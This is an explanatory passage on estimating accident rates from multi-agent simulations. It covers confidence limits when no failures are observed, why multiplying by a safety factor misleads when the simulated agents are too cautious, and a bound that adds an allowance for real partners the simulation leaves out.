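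A safety factor does not help when the simulated failure rate is zero, because zero times any number is still zero. Part of the problem is that a limited number of runs can miss rare failures. If no failure occurs in $N$ independent runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the simulated rate is about $3/N$. For 1,000 runs, this limit is 0.3 percent, and a safety factor of 10 raises it to 3 percent.

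But this calculation covers only failures that the simulated agents can cause. Two agents with a hand-written rule to be Cautious will have no accidents in a million runs, which gives an upper limit of 0.0003 percent, or 0.003 percent with a factor of 10. If one of the real agents plays Exploit, the accident rate is 30 percent. More runs make the estimate worse, because they lower the limit without making the agents more realistic. Reid and colleagues warn against treating an absence of observed failures as proof of safety. For rare failures, they recommend adversarial tests and deliberate disruptions rather than many repetitions of normal conditions.

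An allowance for unknown agents is more useful than a multiplier in this case. Suppose a share $w$ of real partners behave in ways that the simulation leaves out, and the system under test fails at most a fraction $h$ of the time with them. If the system's own behavior doesn't change, then

$$\text{real failure rate} \;\le\; (1-w)\,p + w\,h.$$

With $p = 0$, $w = 1$ percent and $h = 30$ percent, the limit is 0.3 percent. If the modeler has no evidence about $h$, they can set it to 100 percent, which raises the limit to 1 percent. They have to get $w$ from outside the simulation, for example by monitoring how often real partners do something that no simulated agent did.
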